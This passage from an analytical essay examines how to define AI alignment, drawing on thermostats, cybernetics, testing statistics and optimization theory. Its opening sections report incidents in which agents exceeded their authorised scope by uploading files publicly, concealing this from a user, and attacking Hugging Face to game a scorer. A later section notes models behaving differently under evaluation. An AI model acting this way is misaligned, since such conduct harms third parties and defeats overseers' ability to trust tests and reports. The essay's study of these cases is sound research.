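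Some of the first cases that OpenAI disclosed show that a system can behave incorrectly and still produce a good outcome. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that worked out the answer to a question about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it, without telling the user. The answer may well have been right. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a clearer case from April 2026, in which a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble sharing the files with one another, so one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link.

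The second case is clearer because the instruction existed before the agents started. People can write down instructions and safety constraints in advance. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a long public document that the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. "Intended goals" are less definite, so that part of the definition leaves room for the kind of hindsight that Großmann warns about.

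The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of these took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

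Under a rule about authorised scope, the agents' conduct was misaligned because they entered another company's systems, which their assignment didn't cover. It would have been misaligned even if the attack had failed or Hugging Face had suffered no damage. Harm does affect how OpenAI handles a case. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the company said the incident would have gone to its "Large Investigation" track, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties.

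The rule does not explain why the agents did it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they acted as if they wanted a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. Some also took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. One could describe such an agent as trying to pass a test, helping its group, or (following Summerfield and colleagues) playing a part that the message board suggested to it. Under any of these descriptions, it was outside its authorised scope.

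Under METR's catalogue, an agent must also exceed its scope *knowingly* to count as overreaching. The Hugging Face agents seem to meet this condition. METR reports that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope, and Großmann quotes one that noted this in its written reasoning but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. But "knowingly" makes the definition depend on the agent's beliefs again. Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs could instead require that the agent's written reasoning mention the limit before the agent crosses it. An agent that crossed the limit without writing about it would then not count as overreaching, even if it knew about the limit.

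People who have to repair a system usually want to explain its behaviour as well as classify it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated its own cybersecurity incidents and identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A scope rule doesn't distinguish between them. The difference presumably matters to Anthropic, because training a model to recognize that it is on the real internet won't help much if it would have gone ahead anyway.

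### What a clean test shows

Incident reports describe what a system has already done. But to call a system aligned over *X*, one has to know about all the inputs in *X*, and the usual way to find out is to test some of them.

Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

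$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If the failure rate were above about 0.1%, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. That bound would be reassuring for a thermostat, but a system that handles a million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day and still be within it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Großmann adds that a system that copies itself can spread a single failure to others.

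The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. Suppose a thermostat has jammed in the "on" position. A tester who tries it on 3,000 winter readings, all below 20°C, will find no failures, and her bound of 0.1% will be correct for winter readings. But the thermostat will be wrong every time in a heatwave. Testing more winter readings would lower the bound without showing how the thermostat behaves in hot weather. Programs whose learned goal matches the intended one only in training (goal misgeneralization) can pass a test in the same way.

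A thermostat behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but a trained model may not. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. If a system responds to signs of being tested, test inputs and ordinary inputs come from different distributions, however carefully the tester imitates ordinary use.

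Hostile users cause a further difficulty because they don't pick their inputs at random. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is *absent*, including behaviour that someone could elicit under conditions the evaluation didn't include. On this view, a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. A safety claim gains support by surviving severe attempts to refute it, so a hundred trials by someone trying hard to break the system might support it more than 3,000 routine ones, even though they would give a much looser statistical bound.

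### Whether anyone could certify alignment

A mathematical proof would avoid sampling, but Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can provide one for AI systems in general. According to Agarwal, a procedure can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three: *soundness* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *completeness* (it never rejects an aligned one) and *tractability* (its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system).

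For any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs, although only one is aligned. A tester who relies on these outputs must give both systems the same verdict. If she certifies both, her procedure is unsound, and if she rejects both, it is incomplete.

Agarwal's example is a family of systems that take a number between 0 and 1. Each has a threshold, and outputs 1 if the number is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart. More generally, after *n* tests a sound tester may have to reject aligned systems whose thresholds fill an interval of length at least

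$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

which is 1/20 for nine tests.

The example is weaker than it first appears, because a tester who knows that the line is at 0.05 can tell the two systems apart by testing that one input. The bound holds because Agarwal puts the line in the worst place *after* the tester has chosen her tests. This is probably realistic for AI systems, since nobody knows in advance which inputs will reveal a difference.

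The argument also assumes that the tester sees only outputs. Someone who can read a sorting program can prove that it sorts every possible list, to use Agarwal's example of what a proof achieves. For procedures that examine the system itself, Agarwal relies on older results about computation. Checking a property of a standard feedforward neural network is NP-hard, so unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no tractable procedure does it correctly for every network. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can do this for every system, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that the language models in use have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, and also distinguishes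 problems that no procedure can solve from problems that take too long to solve.

These are worst-case results about procedures meant to work for every system, and a particular system may be easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* recommends building systems only from components known to preserve the desired property. It says the main practical difficulty would then be defining the judge function, which specifies the permitted outputs.

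Agarwal also describes what is possible for someone who gives up one of the three properties.

| Property given up | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractability | Exact solvers | A correct verdict on a small network, perhaps after a very long time |
| Completeness | Calculating limits on the outputs over a bounded region of inputs | A guarantee for that region only |
| Soundness | Tests, benchmarks and scores | An estimate, with some chance of passing a misaligned system |

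To illustrate the second row, Agarwal trained a very small network to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The method could certify boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may not have had the property over the whole square, in which case it would have been wrong to certify the whole square.

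The 3,000 clean trials belong in the last row, along with most published safety claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts this figure as accurate for the prompts OpenAI used, but points out that it puts no limit on how GPT-4 might behave with other prompts.

All of this assumes that alignment depends on behaviour over an open-ended set of inputs. Agarwal accepts that a definition restricted to a finite set of test cases would escape the argument about testing, but objects that it would reduce alignment to passing the test. This weakens the claim that behavioural definitions can be checked. They are easiest to check when *X* is small, but a small *X* also lets through accidental matches, such as the stopped clock when the only input is "ten past four".

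## Alignment as returning to a target after disturbance

Some definitions of purpose rely on a system's ability to return to a target after something has pushed it away. Applied to alignment, they imply that a system with this ability is aligned with the target. An inspector can test a clock for this ability by moving its hands to the wrong time, without waiting for it to show the wrong time on its own. A stopped clock stays where she set it. An ordinary working clock keeps running but stays wrong by the same amount. A radio-controlled clock checks itself against a broadcast time signal and returns to the correct time, so it is the only one of the three aligned with the correct time in this sense.

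### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says this work led to a short essay that they wrote with Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

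*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes an object only by its input and output, and leaves out its internal structure. It defines behaviour as any change in the object, relative to its surroundings, that can be detected from outside. It then classifies behaviour in four steps, and each step after the first divides only one group from the step before.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
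| --- | --- | --- |
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour along the way | A frog striking at a fly moves too fast to use any |
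| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat runs to where the mouse will be, an amoeba just follows |

A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The torpedo's goal, for example, is contact with a ship. This definition suits alignment with an external target because the goal is a relation to something outside the torpedo.

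A designer's purpose isn't enough to make a machine purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that its movement is purposeful, because it doesn't move towards a specific final condition. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds that theories of this kind don't require a designer either. A system that came about by accident could be goal-directed if it had the right organisation, and a weapon could pursue innocent people against its designer's wishes. These theories therefore define goal-directedness without assuming intentions in the system or in its origin.

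Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next, in a way that reduces the difference. They do refer to intentions, because they say people get the concept of purpose from being aware of their own voluntary actions. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses the purpose and not the muscle movements. But an engineer can check a torpedo for negative feedback without asking whether it is aware of anything.

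Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but corrects too strongly, overshooting further each time until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he brings a glass to his mouth. Suppose the machine is 1 metre too far left and each correction is 2.2 times as large as it should be. It will then be 1.2 metres too far right, then 1.44 metres too far left, and so on. Every correction is in the right direction, but the machine ends up further away. A machine with reversed steering would make its first correction in the wrong direction. One can therefore sometimes tell clumsiness from opposition by which way a system responds to an error, without mentioning its motives.

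### The thermostat as an equation

The strength of the feedback matters as well as its direction. Let *T* be the temperature of a room, *O* the temperature outside and *t* the time in hours, and suppose that

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.1(O - T) + k(20 - T)$$

The first term is the heat that passes through the walls. The second is the effect of the thermostat, which in this simplified version can cool as well as heat, and does so more strongly the further the room is from 20°C. The number *k* measures how strongly it responds to a given difference. A dead heater makes *k* zero, and reversed wiring makes it negative.

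The room settles at the temperature where the two terms cancel. Provided *k* is greater than −0.1, this is

$$T^* = 20 + \frac{0.1}{0.1 + k}(O - 20)$$

The fraction in the middle is how much the room temperature changes for each degree of change outdoors. With *k* = 0.9 it is one tenth, so a day that is 10 degrees colder makes the room 1 degree colder. With the dead heater it is 1. With *k* = −0.05 it is 2, because the device removes heat from a room that is already too cold.

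| Device | Room when it is 10°C outside | Room when it is 0°C outside | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead heater, *k* = 0 | 10°C | 0°C | 10 |
| Working, *k* = 0.9 | 19°C | 18°C | 1 |
| Wired backwards, *k* = −0.05 | 0°C | −20°C | 20 |
| Working, *k* = 0.9, but set to 25°C | 23.5°C | 22.5°C | 1 |

If *k* were below −0.1, the room would have no stable temperature. Once it was cold enough, it would keep getting colder for as long as the equation held.

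For the last row, someone has turned the dial, which replaces 20 with 25 in both places in the formula. The room still loses only 1 degree when the weather changes. This thermostat resists disturbance as well as the one set to 20°C, but a householder who wants 20°C will find the room too warm on both days. Resistance to the weather depends on *k*, while the temperature the device maintains also depends on the dial. Measuring only how much the room's temperature changes would not distinguish the two devices.

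To find out whether the device is aligned with the householder's 20°C target, the inspector has to measure where the room settles rather than just read the dial. A thermostat set to 22°C with *k* = 0.9 would hold the room at 20.8°C on the milder day and 19.8°C on the colder one, closer to the target on both days than the thermostat set to 20°C would. The room settles below the setting because this kind of feedback supplies heat only while there is some error.

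The inspector also has to choose the right disturbances. If it is 20°C outside and the working, dead and backwards devices are all set to 20°C, the room settles at 20°C with any of them. If someone then warms the room by opening an oven, it returns to 20°C in all three cases. The excess warmth falls by about 63% in 1 hour with the working device, 10 hours with the dead one and 20 hours with the backwards one. An inspector who used only this test and waited long enough would pass all three.

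### Excluding the ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball as passive, since it doesn't supply the energy for its movement. But their scheme also classes a soaring bird as passive, however skilfully it steers. Others have instead tried to distinguish systems by how their response to a disturbance comes about.

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a relation called directive correlation. Roughly, a response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome if some earlier event affects both, and if they would still match in the way the outcome requires across a range of variations in that event. For example, a cold front makes the house lose more heat and, through the sensor, makes the heater run harder. If the front had been milder, both changes would have been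 smaller and the room would still have stayed warm. If the heater were broken, only the heat loss would change. As Tugby notes, the definition is counterfactual, so a single lucky match doesn't satisfy it.

Ernest Nagel (1961) began with the two traditional signs of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity (many routes to the end state) and persistence (compensation for disturbances). Since the ball shows both, Nagel added a third condition that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others, within limits.

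If someone pushes the ball 2 cm up the side of the bowl, its weight and the slope at that point determine the force that pulls it back. In a cold room, by contrast, the heater can be on or off, as the dead heater shows. Nagel's own example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. The spread of the arms matches the engine's speed only because someone has connected the governor to the engine. If an engineer disconnects them, any speed can go with any spread.

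Bedau points out that Nagel doesn't make clear which variables have to be independent, and argues that no reading excludes the right systems. If any two variables will do, a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes its length independently of gravity. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet under it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood, since each responds only to the concentration of water. Requiring the restoring force to be independent of the disturbance would exclude the systems that the theory was meant to describe, because the two are closely matched in a good regulator.

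Nagel replied to an earlier critic that the disturbance and the response must be independent except for the match that the system itself brings about. They are independent in this sense when the governor is disconnected. Bedau answers that the ball's disturbance and response are also independent when someone smashes the bowl. The bowl's shape is as much a part of the system as the governor's linkage, and without it nothing pushes the ball back. This seems right. A defender could still say that the governor has a separate part that registers the engine's speed, and that the ball has nothing comparable. But then feedback would distinguish the governor from the ball, instead of independence.

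Making a system more complex doesn't make it goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. He thinks these systems aren't goal-directed because they lack value. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble's movements would be good for the animal, so the marble would be part of a goal-directed system. It would still roll as it does in an ordinary bowl, so on Bedau's account a description of the mechanism alone can't settle whether a system has a goal.

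Bedau holds that what is good for something doesn't depend on what a third party thinks of it. This makes value less useful for defining alignment with someone's instructions. For example, a thermostat can be aligned with its setting even if the householder chose a temperature that is bad for her health.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the cybernetic definition covered far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, he observes that a static object counts as behaving if other objects move around it, because it changes relative to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues hadn't defined "correlation", so he took it to mean any mutual relation between two things, in which case a boulder reaches a definite correlation with every car that parks beside it.

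*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls drove the car instead of a person. Taylor thought that purpose involved belief and desire, but he used "belief" broadly. On his view, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

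The boulder is not a serious problem for the full definition, because it supplies no energy and corrects no errors. Taylor's point about correlation is harder to answer, because nearly everything stands in some relation to something else, and an observer can call that relation the goal afterwards. Fixing the target in advance prevents this. If the target is for the boulder to stay beside a particular gatepost, someone can roll it away and see whether it comes back. Taylor's objection is therefore weaker against a definition of alignment than against a definition of purpose.

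### Pursuing something that isn't there

The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued in 1959 that a system can pursue something that doesn't exist. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is presumably hunting a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach a correlation with or receive signals from. Tugby treats this as part of a wider problem of failure. Theories based on observed plasticity and persistence can attribute a goal to a system only if similar systems have reached it, but some goals are rarely or never reached.

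The obvious reply is that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby shows that this counterfactual has the same problem as definitions of dispositions, such as fragility, in terms of what would happen under certain conditions. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then have left the mouse alone, but it is still hunting a mouse now. Adding the condition that the cat keeps its present psychological and physical properties for long enough solves the salmon case, but not cases where outside interference leaves the animal itself unchanged. For example, a bird of prey may miss every time because its prey casts confusing shadows.

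Adding the condition that nothing gets in the way doesn't solve the problem, because the possible obstacles can't all be listed. If an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no counterfactual definition can work. He suggests taking seriously the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, perhaps a kind of disposition, which explains why the counterfactuals are true. A definition of alignment could use such a property without assuming intentions, but directedness would then be basic, not explained in mechanical terms.

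Another reply is that the system contains a representation of its goal, which can exist even when the goal doesn't. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally represent anything. But many of them can be explained without this reply, because their target is a state, not an object. A thermostat set to 20°C compares the current temperature with its setting. Both exist in a freezing room, so the thermostat needs no signal from a room at 20°C.

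The counterfactual also correctly classifies the first faulty thermostat as aligned and the second as misaligned. The first would have warmed the room if its heater had worked, while the second has a working heater and moves the room further from the target temperature. This result depends on treating the dead heater as an obstacle and the reversed wires as part of the system. If the reversed wires also counted as an obstacle, both thermostats would count as aligned.

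### Attractors and basins

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves, and its basin is the wider set of starting states from which it does so. For the ball, the attractor is the bottom of the bowl and the basin is everywhere inside the rim. In the thermostat equation with *k* = 0.9 and 0°C outside, the attractor is 18°C, and every starting temperature belongs to its basin. A real heater has limited power, so a room can get too cold for the heater to bring it back to 18°C.

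In 2023, Francis Heylighen proposed that goal-directedness is convergence to an attractor. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his account as saying that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin. Heylighen shows that the classical signs of goal-directedness follow from this, including plasticity, persistence and equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings). He restricts the account to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are. A heated room in winter qualifies, since it cools as soon as the heater stops. The restriction excludes a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no energy to stay there.

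The restriction doesn't separate the working thermostat from the one with reversed wiring. Both use energy to hold the room away from the outdoor temperature, and with *k* = −0.05 the room has an attractor at −20°C on the colder day. If the attractor is the goal, the reversed thermostat achieves it by making the room very cold. Defining alignment therefore requires an external target. Let *G* be the states that satisfy the target and *D* the disturbances that matter. The system is aligned with *G* over *D* if, after any disturbance in *D*, it returns to *G* and stays there. Suppose *G* is a room between 18°C and 22°C, and *D* includes any outdoor temperature from 0°C to 10°C. The working thermostat set to 20°C is then aligned, but the one set to 25°C and the two faulty ones are not. This definition involves an intention only if *G* comes from one.

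The biologist Daniel McShea holds that a goal-directed system moves within a larger field that guides it, as a bacterium moves up a gradient of food. The system can recover from mistakes because the field is still there when it strays. This helps explain Scheffler's cat, since the smell of mice can remain after the mice are gone. But being guided by a field isn't enough for alignment. A heat-seeking missile that follows a decoy flare responds correctly to the heat around it but misses the aircraft. McShea's account fits the thermostat less well, because the thermostat reads the temperature of the surrounding air, but its target of 20°C is set on the dial.

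### Returning in some respects but not others

A system may restore one of its features after a disturbance and leave another changed. Cool and colleagues study this in Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its value from those of its neighbours. Some patterns hold their shape and travel across the grid. They blocked off parts of the grid, so that nearby cells received no information from there, and released four kinds of pattern in ten layouts, facing in each of 360 directions. Although nobody had designed any of the patterns to avoid anything, three kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions. The fourth usually broke down on contact.

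To explain the turning, Cool and colleagues placed a small blocked patch at each point of each pattern in turn. Some patches destroyed the pattern, while others hardly affected it, and it soon recovered its shape and kept travelling in nearly the same direction. Large turns happened only when the pattern survived but was badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The points where a patch caused these turns lay next to the points where a patch destroyed the pattern, which suggests that the pattern had come close to the edge of its basin.

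Each pattern's attractor is a family of states with the same shape but different positions and headings. The pattern returns to the family, but not necessarily to the same member of it, so a knock can permanently change its heading. The three kinds that avoid the blocked regions do so because the way they recover their shape happens to turn them away. Cool and colleagues stress that it might have turned them towards the regions instead.

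Whether such a pattern is aligned depends on which feature the target concerns. It is aligned with a target of keeping its shape, over the disturbances it survives, but not with a target of travelling north, because it never corrects its heading. An observer who wanted it to stay out of the blocked regions might be satisfied for a long time, though nothing in the pattern tracks those regions as such. The same question of which feature matters arises if a thermostat keeps the air at exactly the householder's 20°C while the humidity drifts.

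Cool and colleagues criticise Heylighen's restriction because it would exclude Lenia, which has no energy variable, however rich its behaviour. They prefer to place the ball, the Lenia patterns and human beings on one scale, according to features such as how many free variables an attractor has and what happens near the edge of its basin. They leave open whether such features can measure goal-directedness in general. A higher place on this scale would not by itself mean better alignment, because it would show how flexibly a system recovers, not whether it returns to a state anyone wanted.

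### Goals that a system has for itself

Other researchers exclude the ball by asking what returning to the target does for the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that restoring an attractor is too weak a condition for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but they differ in where the standard for success comes from. A cell makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, and if it fails, it dies. On their account, its goal-directedness is its tendency to maintain the organisation it needs to stay alive. A thermostat doesn't rebuild itself by keeping a room warm, and its function comes from its designer or user.

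Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also base goals on self-maintenance. They treat an organism's goals as temporary attractors in its interaction with its surroundings, linked as means and ends to the maintenance of the whole. An organism can then make a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone outside it or on how its ancestors evolved.

These accounts give a clear reason to deny that the ball has a goal, but they define a system's *own* goal, not its alignment with an external target. Yeast keeps itself alive by fermenting sugar, which suits a brewer, but its self-maintenance doesn't depend on whether the beer is good. If the alcohol kills the yeast at the strength the brewer wanted, the process has met her target even though the yeast has failed by its own standard of staying alive. A thermostat has no standard of its own, and these accounts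 deny that it is an agent because its target is assigned from outside. It can still be aligned with that target, such as 20°C.

A user who assigns the target must also decide which system it applies to. In the equation, *k* combines the sensor, the wiring and the heater, so it is zero if the heater is dead or if the house has no thermostat. Judging the room by whether it returns to 20°C therefore gives the same result in both cases, even though the thermostat works correctly in the first. Alex Flint's notion of an optimizing system, a physical process that moves to a small target set from a wide basin despite disturbance, likewise applies to the whole process rather than to any one part.

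## Alignment as helping a larger system reach its target

A definition that applies only to whole processes can still help an observer judge one part, by comparing what the process does with and without that part. Two definitions of alignment work this way, and both come from the discussion of *The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint.

### Optimization without an optimizer

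An optimizing system, as Flint defines it, tends to move into a small *target configuration set* from any configuration in a larger set, called the basin, even when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete physical arrangement of the system's parts.

His first example is a computer calculating the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess *x* and changes it step by step to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. Each step replaces *x* with

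$$x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next step lowers it to 2.916, and it keeps falling towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. If someone overwrites the guess with a number above about 22, which is outside the basin, the program overshoots by more at every step and never recovers.

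Another example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. The builders have intentions, but the definition depends only on where the builders and bricks, taken as one physical system, end up.

Flint leaves out the agent because he thinks many optimizing systems can't be divided into an engine that optimizes and an object that it optimizes. A tree grows to full size from a seed, and often regrows after someone cuts through its trunk, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Its DNA can't do this alone, since it needs the machinery of the cell and the water that the roots collect. Even when a part is essential, it may be wrong to call it the optimizer. A person without a liver would stop earning money, but that doesn't mean the liver optimizes her income. Flint compares looking for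 the optimizing part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system under this definition, though a weak one. Flint then adds a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance. But reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny physical change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Adding the robot makes the system retargetable.

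### Adding a helper

In the discussion of the essay, Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimizing system for the task's target. On his definition of alignment, an AI system is aligned with its user if the two together form an optimizing system for what the user wants. Flint replied with a slightly different definition. He starts with a person trying to get something done, who is presumably already part of an optimizing system. An AI system is aligned if adding it to that system leaves the target set unchanged but changes how quickly or robustly the system converges to it. Both were discussing highly capable AI systems that emerge from training, but their definitions also work for much simpler helpers.

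Suppose a woman is walking along an endless straight line towards a target ten steps away, where she will stop. She is easily distracted, so each step takes her towards the target with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. On average, she gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of a step each time, so she needs 10/0.2 = 50 steps. In general, if *d* is her distance from the target and *p* is the probability of a step towards it, the average number of steps is

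$$\frac{d}{2p-1}$$

provided *p* is above 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, she tends to drift away, and her chance of ever arriving is only (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*d*</sup>.

| Who is with her | Chance of a step towards the target | Chance of ever arriving | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.6 | 100% | 50 |
| A helper | 0.8 | 100% | about 17 |
| A nuisance | 0.55 | 100% | 100 |
| A saboteur | 0.4 | 1.7% | none, since she usually never arrives |

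The helper also makes her more robust. If a wind lowers the chance of a step towards the target by 0.15, she has only a 13% chance of ever arriving without the helper. With the helper, she is certain to arrive, and takes 33 steps on average.

Both definitions count the helper as aligned and the saboteur as misaligned, but they handle the nuisance less well. She still reaches the same target, although he doubles the length of her walk. Taken literally, Flint's definition counts him as aligned because it requires only a change in speed, though Flint presumably meant an improvement. Shah's definition is even broader and includes a pebble in her pocket, since she and the pebble also form an optimizing system. A definition should therefore require a helper to make convergence faster or more robust.

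Measuring a helper's effect against what would happen if he left can give the wrong answer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan considers a game in which his side would be more likely to win if someone removed him, even though he isn't playing to lose. Similarly, suppose that if the helper left, the walker's sister would take over and raise the probability to 0.9. The walk would then take 12.5 steps, so the walker is slower with the helper than she would be without him. Filan thinks that Flint's definition of optimization handles the game correctly because it is based on where the whole system goes. But Flint's definition of alignment compares the system with and without the helper. It gives the right answer here only if "without the helper" means that nobody helps, rather than that someone replaces him.

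Comparing a system with and without a part also helps tell the faulty thermostats apart. In the house with the dead heater, adding the first thermostat makes no difference. But Flint says an object that solves a task should do so in a reasonably broad range of environments. In houses with working heaters, the first thermostat makes the room converge on 20°C, while the one with reversed wiring drives the room away from that temperature, so only the first is aligned over a range of houses.

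### Where intent alignment goes

Neither Shah nor Flint found a good way for the framework to express intent alignment, which means that a system is *trying* to do what its principal wants. Shah said that intent alignment requires some notion of motivation, goals or trying, which the framework deliberately leaves out, and he saw this as a drawback.

Flint tentatively suggested that an intent-aligned system might be one that meets his definition but is less robust. Alternatively, it might be one that would achieve the goal in a large set of benign environments, though perhaps not after unlikely mistakes or in unlikely conditions. The second suggestion fits the thermostat with the dead heater, because that thermostat would warm most houses. It fits Christiano's assistant less well, because the assistant would buy apples in every shop, however benign. Someone could call the assistant's false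 belief an unlikely mistake, but the spiteful saboteur would behave the same way. Flint acknowledged that his suggestions missed the spirit of Christiano's idea, which he took to be about looking inside an AI system and understanding its goals, and Shah agreed.

### A helper that moves the target

Suppose a different helper doesn't change how the woman walks, but persuades her that halfway is far enough. She now stops after 25 steps on average instead of 50. An observer who measured only how soon she stopped would think this helper had doubled her speed.

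On Flint's definition, the persuader isn't aligned, because he has changed the target set. On Shah's definition, it depends on when the user has to want the outcome. He is misaligned if she has to want it before he arrives, but aligned if she only has to want it afterwards. In the second case, any system that can talk its user into wanting whatever it delivers is also aligned, so an AI system could become better aligned just by becoming more persuasive. Shah's definition therefore has to use what the user wanted before the system began to influence her.

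Fixing the target in advance causes trouble when she has a good reason to change her mind. Suppose she is walking to a shop, not knowing that it has closed, and there is another shop halfway. A friend tells her about the closure, so she stops at the halfway shop. Her target when she set out was the end of the walk, and the friend has moved it to the same place as the persuader did.

One solution is to describe her original target as buying bread. The friend then helps her reach it, because the halfway shop sells bread, while the persuader doesn't help if he makes her stop without buying any. But this description requires knowing why she is walking, which her movements along the line may not reveal.

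Flint's definition suggests another solution, since his target set is where the system tends to go, which may differ from where she currently expects to go. If her friend hadn't told her the shop was closed, she would have taken 50 steps on average to reach it and another 25 to go back to the open one. Her friend cuts the total from 75 steps to 25 without changing her final position, so he is aligned. Someone who falsely tells her that an open shop has closed changes her final position, so that person isn't aligned. This distinguishes the friend from the liar without referring to what she believes or wants.

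This only works because she would have discovered the truth herself. Suppose instead that the far shop is open, but its bread is slowly making customers ill and nobody would ever have traced the illness to the bread. Flint's definition counts a friend who warns her as misaligned because he changes where she ends up, even though she would be grateful for the warning.

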